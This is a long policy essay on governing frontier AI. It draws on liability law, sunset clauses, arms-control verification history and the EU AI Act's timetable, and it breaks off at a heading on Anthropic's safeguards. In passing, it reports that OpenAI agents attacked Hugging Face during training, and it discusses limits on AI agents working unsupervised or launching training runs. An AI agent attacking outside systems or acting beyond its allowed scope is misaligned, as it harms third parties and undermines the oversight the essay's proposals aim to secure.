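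Liability makes a company pay for harm after it causes it, which gives companies a reason to take precautions. Keith (2026) explains in *Panel*, an account of a discussion in Washington, that a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between them. Such a claim is hard to establish when several parties have modified an open model, or when nobody intended what an agent did. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) both find gaps in current law, which Rossini considers especially important for model developers.

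Even a perfect liability law would do little about the largest catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company with assets $A$ has a probability $p$ of causing harm $L$, it expects to pay only

$$p \cdot \min(A, L).$$

A company with assets of \$1 trillion and a 1 per cent chance of causing \$10 trillion in harm would expect to pay \$10 billion, while society's expected loss would be \$100 billion. The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Insurers would have a reason to inspect the companies they cover, but they cannot pay unlimited claims either, and nobody could collect compensation after human extinction.

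Liability can also discourage reporting, because an honest report may become evidence in a lawsuit. In November, Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reported, citing Bloomberg, that Trump's AI task force had asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. Such a limit may bring in more reports, but it weakens companies' incentive to prevent incidents. A better compromise would protect companies when they report an incident but leave them liable for the harm it causes.

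A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision, usually for a limited time and with a limited number of customers, while the regulator relaxes some rules. The regulator learns how the product behaves before writing permanent rules. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) found that companies that entered it raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years. That is good evidence that sandboxes help young companies find investors, but it does not show that they make products safer or rules better. Sandboxes also suit frontier AI badly, because some of the danger comes before a product has customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during training.

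### Do temporary laws lapse?

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, defends such laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), especially for newly recognised risks. Legislators can act on what little they know and must return to the subject once they know more. The clause also makes deadlock favour a law's opponents, since 41 US senators can usually block its renewal, just as they could block the repeal of a permanent law.

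The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, is a hard test of sunset clauses. Congress gave sixteen of its provisions an end date.

| Due to lapse | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| End of 2005 | Extended all sixteen briefly, then made fourteen permanent and renewed two |
| End of 2009 | Renewed the two, through four successive extensions, until June 2015 |
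| June 2015 | Let them lapse briefly, then restored them but ended the bulk collection of phone records |
| December 2019 | Extended them for three months |
| March 2020 | Did not renew them |

Fourteen of the sixteen temporary powers in the 2001 Patriot Act became permanent when they first came up for renewal, and the other two lasted more than eighteen years. The deadlines still had some effect. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of phone records, opponents could use the approaching expiry date to demand a change.

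Other laws have ended on schedule, such as the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons, which lapsed in 2004 when its ten-year limit expired and Congress did not renew it. A sunset clause forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, and their decision depends largely on who is organised to fight for renewal. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep their powers, while gun owners and manufacturers wanted the ban to end. Similarly, a limit on powerful AI companies might lapse while it is still needed, and a government's access to their data centres might continue long after the need has passed. Sunset clauses are therefore less effective against state powers, which opponents of early limits fear most, than against other rules.

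### If waiting cannot be undone

The main objection to waiting is that the technology and its owners may be too entrenched to change by the time the evidence is clear, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. Competition makes this worse. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety rules contain an escape clause that a less careful competitor could trigger. Anthropic is preparing a share listing, which The New Indian Express expects will value the company at more than \$2 trillion. A company of that size could fight hard against a later rule, and millions of shareholders would have reason to support the company.

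Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that limits also entrench owners, by reducing competition and making a few companies partners of the state. In their view, competitors catch up within months, so no company's lead is permanent unless governments protect it. This is a good answer to the worry about owners, but it makes the worry about the technology more serious. If competitors can match a dangerous model within months, and some of them publish their weights, soon nobody will be able to withdraw the capability.

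This approach then depends on defenders using those months to prepare. Hospitals have to fix their software before attackers get a model that can find the flaws, and laboratories have to screen orders for dangerous materials before a novice can get expert advice from it. The case for few binding rules is strongest where defenders can move that quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's own description of the federal government gives little reason to expect that they will.

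## Whether limits can come before verification

If waiting for evidence is dangerous, governments may want to limit AI before they can check that others are complying. Some supporters of an early limit would accept an unverified one for a while, but those who want monitoring first doubt that rival states ever would. States have argued about this order since 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union proposed plans to control the atomic bomb that put the steps in opposite orders.

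### The two plans of 1946

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the American plan through several drafts. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, proposed three stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit inspectors and exchange information about their raw materials and facilities. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version the next month let each stage begin before the previous one was complete. By March 1946 a group of experts had concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. They wanted a UN authority to own all the world's fissionable material and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed.

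Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made his representative in the UN talks, presented a tougher version in June. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could keep making them until then. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have walked away after the survey having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected. He said the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspections could also have revealed targets for American bombers, and several American generals favoured a preventive war.

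Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days with a plan that put prohibition first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its Security Council veto over the arrangement. Only the United States had bombs, so it alone would have disarmed, with no reliable way of learning whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was building one, and tested it in August 1949.

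Each government thus wanted to start with the step that demanded more of the other. But a fairer order would probably not have saved the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the talks' failure overdetermined. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Both governments were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. When the UN commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

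Zaidi and Dafoe think equal military power might have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. AI looks more promising in that respect, because the United States and China both have frontier companies and could open them to inspection and slow them down at the same time. The two countries would still have to agree on who gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would offer China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing, and better verification would not settle that dispute.

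### Three treaties

SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles in 1972. It involved no inspections, because each country could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to satellite surveillance, which developed in between.

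Satellites can photograph a silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside it. Between 1970 and 1975, the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. That added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited launchers but left both countries free to compete by putting more warheads on each missile. It did not start this practice, which the United States had begun before the agreement.

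The SALT II treaty of 1979 used a counting rule to address the difficulty of verifying how many warheads each missile carried. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. Each side could check this because it could observe the other's flight tests from a distance. The US Senate never approved the treaty.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had a similar result. They limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count in the shipyards. According to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers spent less on these ships for more than a decade but kept competing in other weapons.

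The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries also signed in 1972, followed Gromyko's sequence. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they set up no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

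The members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. The members have still not adopted a protocol. The convention may well have discouraged many countries with only a mild interest in biological weapons, and it made such weapons disreputable. But it did not restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to the United States, and half a century of prohibition has not led to a means of verifying compliance.

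The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 combined its limit with inspections from the start. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

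The second round succeeded with narrower inspections. The Americans asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders also came to see inspection as less dangerous, because they decided that their generals were resisting it largely to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would be embarrassing but would not weaken the country. Both sides understood that some cheating might escape detection.

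### What inspectors see besides cheating

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their arms because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack the state they inspect. They point out that a state can usually dispel its rival's fear of secret cheating by allowing inspections, so that fear alone does not explain why agreements are rare.

In their model, one state may try to arm secretly while the other watches. Suppose that an attempt costs $k$ and succeeds within a given period with probability $\lambda$, and that success would be worth $G$ more to the cheater than being caught. Let $S$ be the value that the agreement creates, which the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, and $\tau$ the probability of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, a state will keep to the agreement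 when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, which happens if the attempt succeeds and becomes known or if the other state detects it first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With $S=10$, $G=20$ and $k=1$, a 12.5 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state from cheating if its secret project has a 20 per cent chance of success. If the project has a 50 per cent chance of success, the required chance of detection is 80 per cent.

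The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, $\tau_{\min}$. There is also a maximum, $\tau_{\max}$, above which the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if

$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}.$$

If inspections revealed nothing useful except cheating, there would be no maximum, and the two states could always find an acceptable level of monitoring, even if the temptation to cheat were enormous.

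Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials mostly took Saddam Hussein's refusals as evidence that he had weapons. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. But he also had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. If a government kept foreign inspectors out of its AI data centres, it might be equally hard to tell whether it was hiding a violation or protecting its security.

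The model also suggests that a modest limit may need less checking than a strict one. In Coe and Vaynman's example, limiting a state that is good at nuclear technology to a hundred weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few secret weapons matter much more when the other side has none. Similarly, if China and the United States agreed only to slow down, a secret project would have to outpace companies that were still advancing to take the lead, whereas under a complete halt even a slow one would eventually get ahead.

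### How data centres compare

Large AI data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's estimate that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large centres that countries could declare. The UN brief on verification notes that the computation used for frontier training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so a secret project might also have to keep growing to keep pace with open ones. Countries could therefore probably limit the number of large data centres, or their total power supply, and check compliance with little more than satellites and spies.

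Checking what a data centre is doing is much harder. The better comparison here is with military aircraft between the wars, which the great powers never managed to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. A company can likewise move its chips from serving customers to training a new model. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma that states want to restrain costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

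*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025, concluded that one state cannot reliably find out what another is computing without its cooperation. Inspections would therefore be necessary, but they could also expose other sensitive information. Private companies own many of the relevant buildings, so inspectors would have less reason to enter military bases. But the same computers may hold model weights, research code and customers' data. The paper also assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

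The temptation to cheat could also be greater than with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after a first strike, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops helping. If leaders believe this, $G$ is very large, and they will insist on a high probability of detection.

The conditions for an agreement on the use of data centres are therefore poor with today's tools, but they could improve as they did before the INF Treaty. Harack and colleagues suggest an approach similar to the sensor at the factory gate, in which countries would install hardware used only for verification and build a data centre that both sides had inspected. This data centre could check sensitive records without showing them to anyone. A trusted third party could also carry out inspections and report only whether each side was complying. The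 CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gives China a reason to doubt such promises.

### How soon verification could be ready

Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They then compared what countries could verify in 2025 with what countries could verify after five years of serious effort.

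| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

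The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating one to two years for Plan A's monitoring equipment. According to the July summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan also assumes that countries have about ten years before someone could assemble enough untraceable compute to undermine a deal, so waiting for better devices would use up part of that period. The cost looks manageable. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at less than \$10 billion, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent added to the cost of each new data centre.

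The engineering has barely begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, in which the firm records the traffic between the chips and repeats some of the computations. Amodo has also graded the 17 lines of engineering work this approach needs. It found only four active and judged seven off track, according to *Fides*, which describes an independent test version of one of the devices. An estimate of one or two years presumably assumes much more money and staff than anyone has committed.

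Cruder measures might be ready sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes several measures to make training impractical while letting companies keep using existing models. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained version of a model before the company finished copying it to the machines that run it. The author guesses that such measures would take around a year to put in place, and that developers would then need at least another year to find ways to train despite them, unless AI greatly sped up their research. Governments would have about two years in total to build something better.

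A comment under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a design for rivals that barely trust each other, recommends another order. Inspectors would first verify how companies run existing models, which is a different problem from verifying training. Until they could check training directly, they would audit finished models. These audits would detect a forbidden model only once it existed, and only if the company submitted it.

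### Limits that people could check now

Some proposals rely on human inspectors for the first few years. Under MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that would reduce the need for inspections. Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective.

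AI Frontiers' August 2026 commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could read internal messages, code and experiment records, question employees and examine the hardware. Many companies already log all of this for their own purposes, so giving inspectors access would not require new technology.

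The inspectors could then enforce several limits:

- They could audit the jobs that use the most compute to see whether AI systems were doing capabilities research on their own.
- They could restrict how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop them from launching training runs.
- They could measure how much a model gains from post-training (the further training that follows its initial training on text) and forbid the release of a model that had gained too much.
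- They could confirm that a data centre had been refitted so that it could run models but not train them from scratch.

This would be an effective way to catch cheating, but it resembles the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that American officials proposed in the early 1980s and then found unacceptable. The commentary answers that a rival can steal most of an AI company's secrets anyway, through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs, so inspectors would reveal little new. That reply is reasonable for algorithms but less convincing for weaknesses in a company's defences. The same commentary says that if either country refused access, the other could slow it down by sabotaging its suppliers or corrupting its training runs. Inspectors who had spent a year inside the company would know how to do that, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

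The comparison with Anthropic's evaluators is also discouraging. Anthropic does not show even METR its model architecture, and the US government would have to let Chinese officials see far more.

A government can still limit its own companies. It can send in auditors it trusts and punish them if they leak, and it doesn't have to worry that they will give targeting information to a foreign military. Domestic limits can therefore come well before international verification, although they would be hard to maintain for long if a rival did not adopt similar limits.

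### Would a FLOP cap repeat SALT I?

A cap on training computation limits something that inspectors can estimate from chips and running time. Like a satellite photograph of a silo, that estimate leaves out part of what matters, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in ability. If better algorithms and data halve the computation needed for a given ability every $h$ years, then after $t$ years a training run of $C$ operations will achieve what used to require

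$$C \times 2^{t/h}.$$

If $h$ is one year, then five years after MIRI's agreement starts, a run at its upper limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start, which is more than three times the EU's present threshold. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of effect even before the agreement starts, which is why they would also restrict research on algorithms.

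The displacement might be weaker than it was with warheads. The United States already had a working design for multiple warheads in 1972 and only had to install them. AI researchers still have to discover better algorithms, and testing new ones takes a lot of compute. A cap on each training run would do little to slow this testing, since a company could run thousands of experiments below the threshold. A cap on the total compute a company uses for research would slow the experiments, but it would also give researchers a strong incentive to find methods that need fewer experiments.

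Because warheads could be hidden, the negotiators of SALT II counted what each side had shown it could do in tests. An AI agreement could similarly test finished models and lower the compute threshold whenever models trained below it became too capable. This would be easier than judging which ideas researchers may pursue. But each reduction would bring smaller training runs under the rule, and inspectors would eventually have to watch university laboratories and small companies as well as a few giant data centres.

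## Whether phases set by date arrive on time

A limit that has to tighten as algorithms improve needs a schedule, and the simplest one is a list of dates agreed at the start. Dates let companies plan ahead. A company that knows it must pass an audit in two years can hire staff and change its record-keeping now, and its competitors face the same deadline. A date also makes a breach obvious, because nobody has to interpret a test result to see that a deadline has passed. But a duty may fall due before anyone can carry it out. The authorities must then either punish people for failing to do the impossible or move the date, and moving it encourages everyone to expect another delay.

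The United States and Russia held most of the weapons covered by two disarmament treaties from the early 1990s. They met the final limits of the START I nuclear treaty on the due date, but finished destroying their chemical weapons years after the other treaty's deadline.

### START I: three ceilings in seven years

START I capped long-range missiles, heavy bombers and the warheads attributed to them. According to the treaty text in NTI's *START I Treaty*, the ceilings fell in three phases, ending 36, 60 and 84 months after the treaty took effect on 5 December 1994. The table compares these ceilings with the force levels in the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001).

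| | Missiles and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, December 1994 | 1,838 | 8,824 |
| Former Soviet Union, December 1994 | 1,956 | 9,568 |
| Ceiling from December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Ceiling from December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Ceiling from December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| United States, December 2001 | 1,238 | 5,949 |
| Former Soviet Union, December 2001 (projected) | 1,140 | 5,520 |

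The two presidents signed START I in July 1991, but its deadlines did not start running until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined as successors to the Soviet Union. Both sides were retiring weapons in the meantime, so when the treaty took effect the United States was already below the first ceilings and the former Soviet states were only about 400 warheads over. By October 1996, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, the United States had made 54 per cent of its required warhead cuts. That would put it at about 7,300 warheads, below the second ceiling three years early.

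In *Train Wreck*, a study of the chemical weapons deadlines, Koplow (2013) calls the nuclear treaties' targets "generous" and says neither country found them especially burdensome. That is clearly true of the first two phases, but the last probably had some effect, since the United States finished only 51 warheads under the ceiling.

START I also let each country choose which weapons to give up. A country could even lower the number of warheads counted on some missiles without scrapping the missiles. The treaty's procedures for eliminating a weapon were so expensive that both countries left some obsolete weapons in the treaty count, which Koplow calls "phantom weapons". These did not disrupt the timetable, because a country under its ceiling could postpone the most expensive work indefinitely.

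Some disputes remained after the final date. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, Russia reported that it had reached 5,518 warheads but still had questions about several other obligations under the treaty. A sensible schedule also doesn't stop governments from abandoning a treaty. START II set further cuts in two phases, but according to NTI, Russia withdrew from it in June 2002 after the United States left the treaty on missile defences.

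### The Chemical Weapons Convention: ten years, then fifteen

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and required its members to destroy all their chemical weapons. For the most dangerous category, the treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* required each country to destroy 1 per cent of its stockpile within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of it within ten. The slow start was meant to build confidence and let countries gain experience before the bulk of the work, but it also left 55 per cent of the stockpile for the last three years.

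The treaty let a country ask for more time to meet an interim date, though this did not move the final one. A country could also ask once for an extension of the final date, to 29 April 2012 at the latest.

None of the countries that had declared weapons by April 2007 had finished destroying them by then. Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, missed the deadline by a few months, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. South Korea and India finished in 2008 and 2009, within their extended deadlines. Russia destroyed its first 1 per cent in April 2003, three years late, and the last of its 40,000 tonnes in September 2017.

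The United States had a destruction plant running before the treaty took effect and met the first two deadlines early, but then fell behind. According to Kucia's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Program to Miss Deadline*, it asked in 2003 to move its deadline for destroying 45 per cent of its stockpile from April 2004 to December 2007, eight months after the original deadline for destroying all of it. The OPCW (2023), which oversees the treaty, confirmed that the United States destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023.

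By the April 2012 deadline, the United States and Russia had each destroyed about 25,000 tonnes, which was 90 per cent of the American stockpile and 62 per cent of the Russian one. Russia still finished first, because the remaining American weapons were among the hardest to destroy and the plants for them were unfinished.

### Why one timetable held

Chemical disarmament cost the United States far more than planned. In 1985 the US Army expected to spend \$1.7 billion and finish in nine years. By 2012 the estimate had passed \$38 billion, with eleven years still to go. By Koplow's figures, the first seven American sites to finish cost about \$28 billion for 24,900 tonnes, or \$1.1 million a tonne. The government expected to spend \$10.6 billion on the 2,850 tonnes at the last two, or \$3.7 million a tonne. Since the first seven sites had held about 90 per cent of the total, a treaty that required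 a 90 per cent cut would have looked like a success in 2012.

Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* put the cost of destroying Russia's stockpile at roughly \$6 billion, which the Russian government could not afford. The United States, Germany and others paid part of it, but Russia did not begin destroying weapons until December 2002.

The technology was not ready either. Many of the weapons were corroded or leaking and still contained explosives. The army had considered using three incinerators on the mainland, but Congress prohibited moving the weapons across state lines, so every storage site needed its own plant. People living near some sites feared the smoke, and Congress then ruled out incineration at the Colorado and Kentucky sites before anyone had shown that an alternative would work on that scale. Those two sites finished last. In 2010 the Defense Department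 concluded that only moving their weapons to existing incinerators offered a reasonable chance of finishing by 2017, but the law forbade it. The officials who had promised the treaty date did not control the state permits or the votes in Congress that it depended on.

Verification explains less of the difference, because inspectors watched both programmes closely. Everyone knew how far behind the chemical one was, and this probably helped to contain the damage by giving other countries little reason to suspect that Washington or Moscow was keeping a secret arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, yet on paper its record of punctuality was better than the chemical programme's. It allowed nine months for destroying stockpiles, and no country publicly reported trouble meeting the date, not even the Soviet Union, which had a secret programme.

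The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed members to suspend a violator's rights, but in December 2011 they chose a softer response to lateness. OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) records that the late countries had to finish "in the shortest time possible", set their own completion dates, report regularly and receive visits. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) calls this an informal noncompliance procedure. Iran objected that the decision did not even recognise that there would be a violation.

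The members may well have been right not to punish anyone, since a fine would not have built the Kentucky plant any faster. But according to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization*, Russia and Iran used the delay to discredit the United States while it was trying to hold Russia and Syria to the same treaty. Under START I, a country that stopped cutting its arsenal would have faced a more immediate risk, because its rival could have stopped too.

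It's hard to see the final deadline in Russia's overall pace. Between April 2003 and April 2012 the country destroyed an average of

$$\frac{62-1}{9} \approx 6.8$$

per cent of its stockpile a year. Over the following five years and five months, after the deadline had passed, the average was

$$\frac{100-62}{5.4} \approx 7.0.$$

These averages include a slow start and some faster years. Russia might have done less without a deadline, but money and working plants seem to have mattered more than the date.

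Negotiators had some warning of the delays, although the OPCW's director-general told members in 2011 that the delays had arisen for reasons "not anticipated during the negotiations". An American negotiator told the Senate in 1994 that Russia had warned of trouble with the ten-year date during the talks, and that the possible extension was a compromise to deal with it. But in the same hearings, a Pentagon official called the American schedule realistic.

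The date that the United States set for itself in 2012 worked much better. It expected to finish in September 2023 and finished two months early, according to EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on the complete destruction of chemical weapons* (2023). By 2012 it had chosen its methods and was building the last two plants, whereas the people who set the earlier dates did not yet know how they would do the work.

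### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin on different dates. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus moved some of those dates.

| Duty or power | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
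| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed duties depend on technical standards. For example, the Act requires the provider of a hiring system to manage its risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but does not define that level. European standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. Most were still unfinished when the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025.

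Supporters of postponement argued that companies could not sensibly prepare, because they would have had to guess what the standards would require and perhaps redo the work later. Small companies, unlike large ones, often can't afford to guess wrong. Several member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

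Opponents, including many civil-society groups, answered that the duties were in the law whether or not the standards were ready. A company can show that it has met a duty without following a standard. People turned down for a job or a loan by faulty software would also wait another sixteen months for the Act's protection. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start lets companies bring more systems to market that stay exempt even after the new date.

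Postponement also affects how seriously companies take the next date. Suppose that preparing on time costs a company $c$, that an unprepared company expects to pay $F$ in fines, and that the company thinks the date will move with probability $r$. Preparing on time pays only if

$$(1-r)F > c.$$

If being ready on time costs €2 million ($c$) and the expected fine is €3 million, the company should wait once it thinks the chance of a postponement is above one in three. After the Omnibus, a company might reasonably think so. The companies that had believed the first date and paid to be ready for it lost the most.

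Both sides have a point, but the case for some delay seems stronger, at least for small companies. The bodies that were late would not have paid the fines. The Act can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules, but a standards body pays nothing for delivering two years late.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan for these more easily, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

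Meanwhile, the rules for general-purpose models, including those above the Act's compute threshold, started on schedule, although their preparation was also late. Under the Act, the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The rules probably started on time because they mostly required documentation and risk assessment, which a small number of well-funded developers were already doing in some form. It also helped that the Commission could not fine anyone during the first year. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

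### New York and Illinois

New York postponed its frontier AI law before anyone had to comply with it. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature, and the amended law starts on 1 January 2027. Developers got about nine more months, but their duties also changed. The delay was partly a renegotiation of the law, so it is weak evidence that 90 days was too short.

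Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its independent audits don't start until 2028. In early December 2026 both laws were still due to take effect in January, although the Trump administration was trying to curb state AI laws.

The New York date and the first Illinois date look easy to meet because large developers already do much the same work for California. The Illinois audits are more likely to be late. They require independent auditors who understand frontier models, and the difficulty of finding such people in 2026 suggests that there are few of them. A shortage of auditors is the most likely cause of any delay, and no developer can fix that alone.

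### What the dates that held had in common

Dates tend to hold when the people who must meet them already know how to do the work and don't have to wait for anyone else. American and Russian engineers knew how to dismantle missiles, and AI developers knew how to write safety frameworks. Dates moved when they depended on something unfinished, such as a plant in Kentucky or a European standard.

Deadlines are also easier to meet when the parties have some choice in how to meet them. START I required cuts of roughly a third, and each country could start with the weapons it wanted least. The chemical treaty required countries to destroy all their weapons, even corroded rockets. But choice can also weaken a limit. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set interim dates at 16, 28 and 40 months, and its members made most of the cuts on time. Koplow notes, however, that Russia met some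 of its limits by moving about 70,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. A company could similarly meet a dated cap on research chips by sending the work to a country without a cap.

Stiff penalties seem to matter less than either condition. The EU postponed its high-risk rules even though they carried large fines, while the parties to START I met their deadlines without the threat of fines.

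By this standard, a date for shifting computing power is more realistic than a date for proving the shift to a rival. Under Larsen and Dean's cap from January 2027, companies would need to change which jobs run on chips they already own, and they could do most of that quickly. Checking the change would take logs and auditors, which companies could have within months if they wanted them. A treaty requiring tamper-resistant monitors in every large data centre by a set date would be much closer to the chemical case, because the engineering has barely begun. Negotiators would do better to fund a working prototype first and set the date afterwards.

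Staging has not removed rigid deadlines. The Chemical Weapons Convention set four deadlines instead of one, and the United States and Russia needed extensions for interim dates as well as the final one. The AI Act set even more deadlines, including dates for duties to begin, for the code of practice and for guidelines on what counts as high-risk. The Commission missed the last two.

The extra dates were still useful. When Russia missed the 1 per cent mark in 2000, the other members had seven years' warning that the final date was unrealistic. They could do little with this warning, because the treaty allowed no extension past 2012. The EU's separate dates also let legislators postpone one set of duties without delaying the rest. If the whole Act had started on a single day, the missing standards for hiring software could also have delayed the rules for frontier models.

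## Whether phases set by a threshold begin when it is crossed

Other phases begin when a model crosses a threshold, rather than on a set date. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote thresholds into their safety policies before their models came near them, and several of those thresholds began to apply in 2025 and 2026. The companies usually added the promised safeguards promptly, often before they were sure that a model needed them, but they were less reliable about keeping their promises to stop.

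### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

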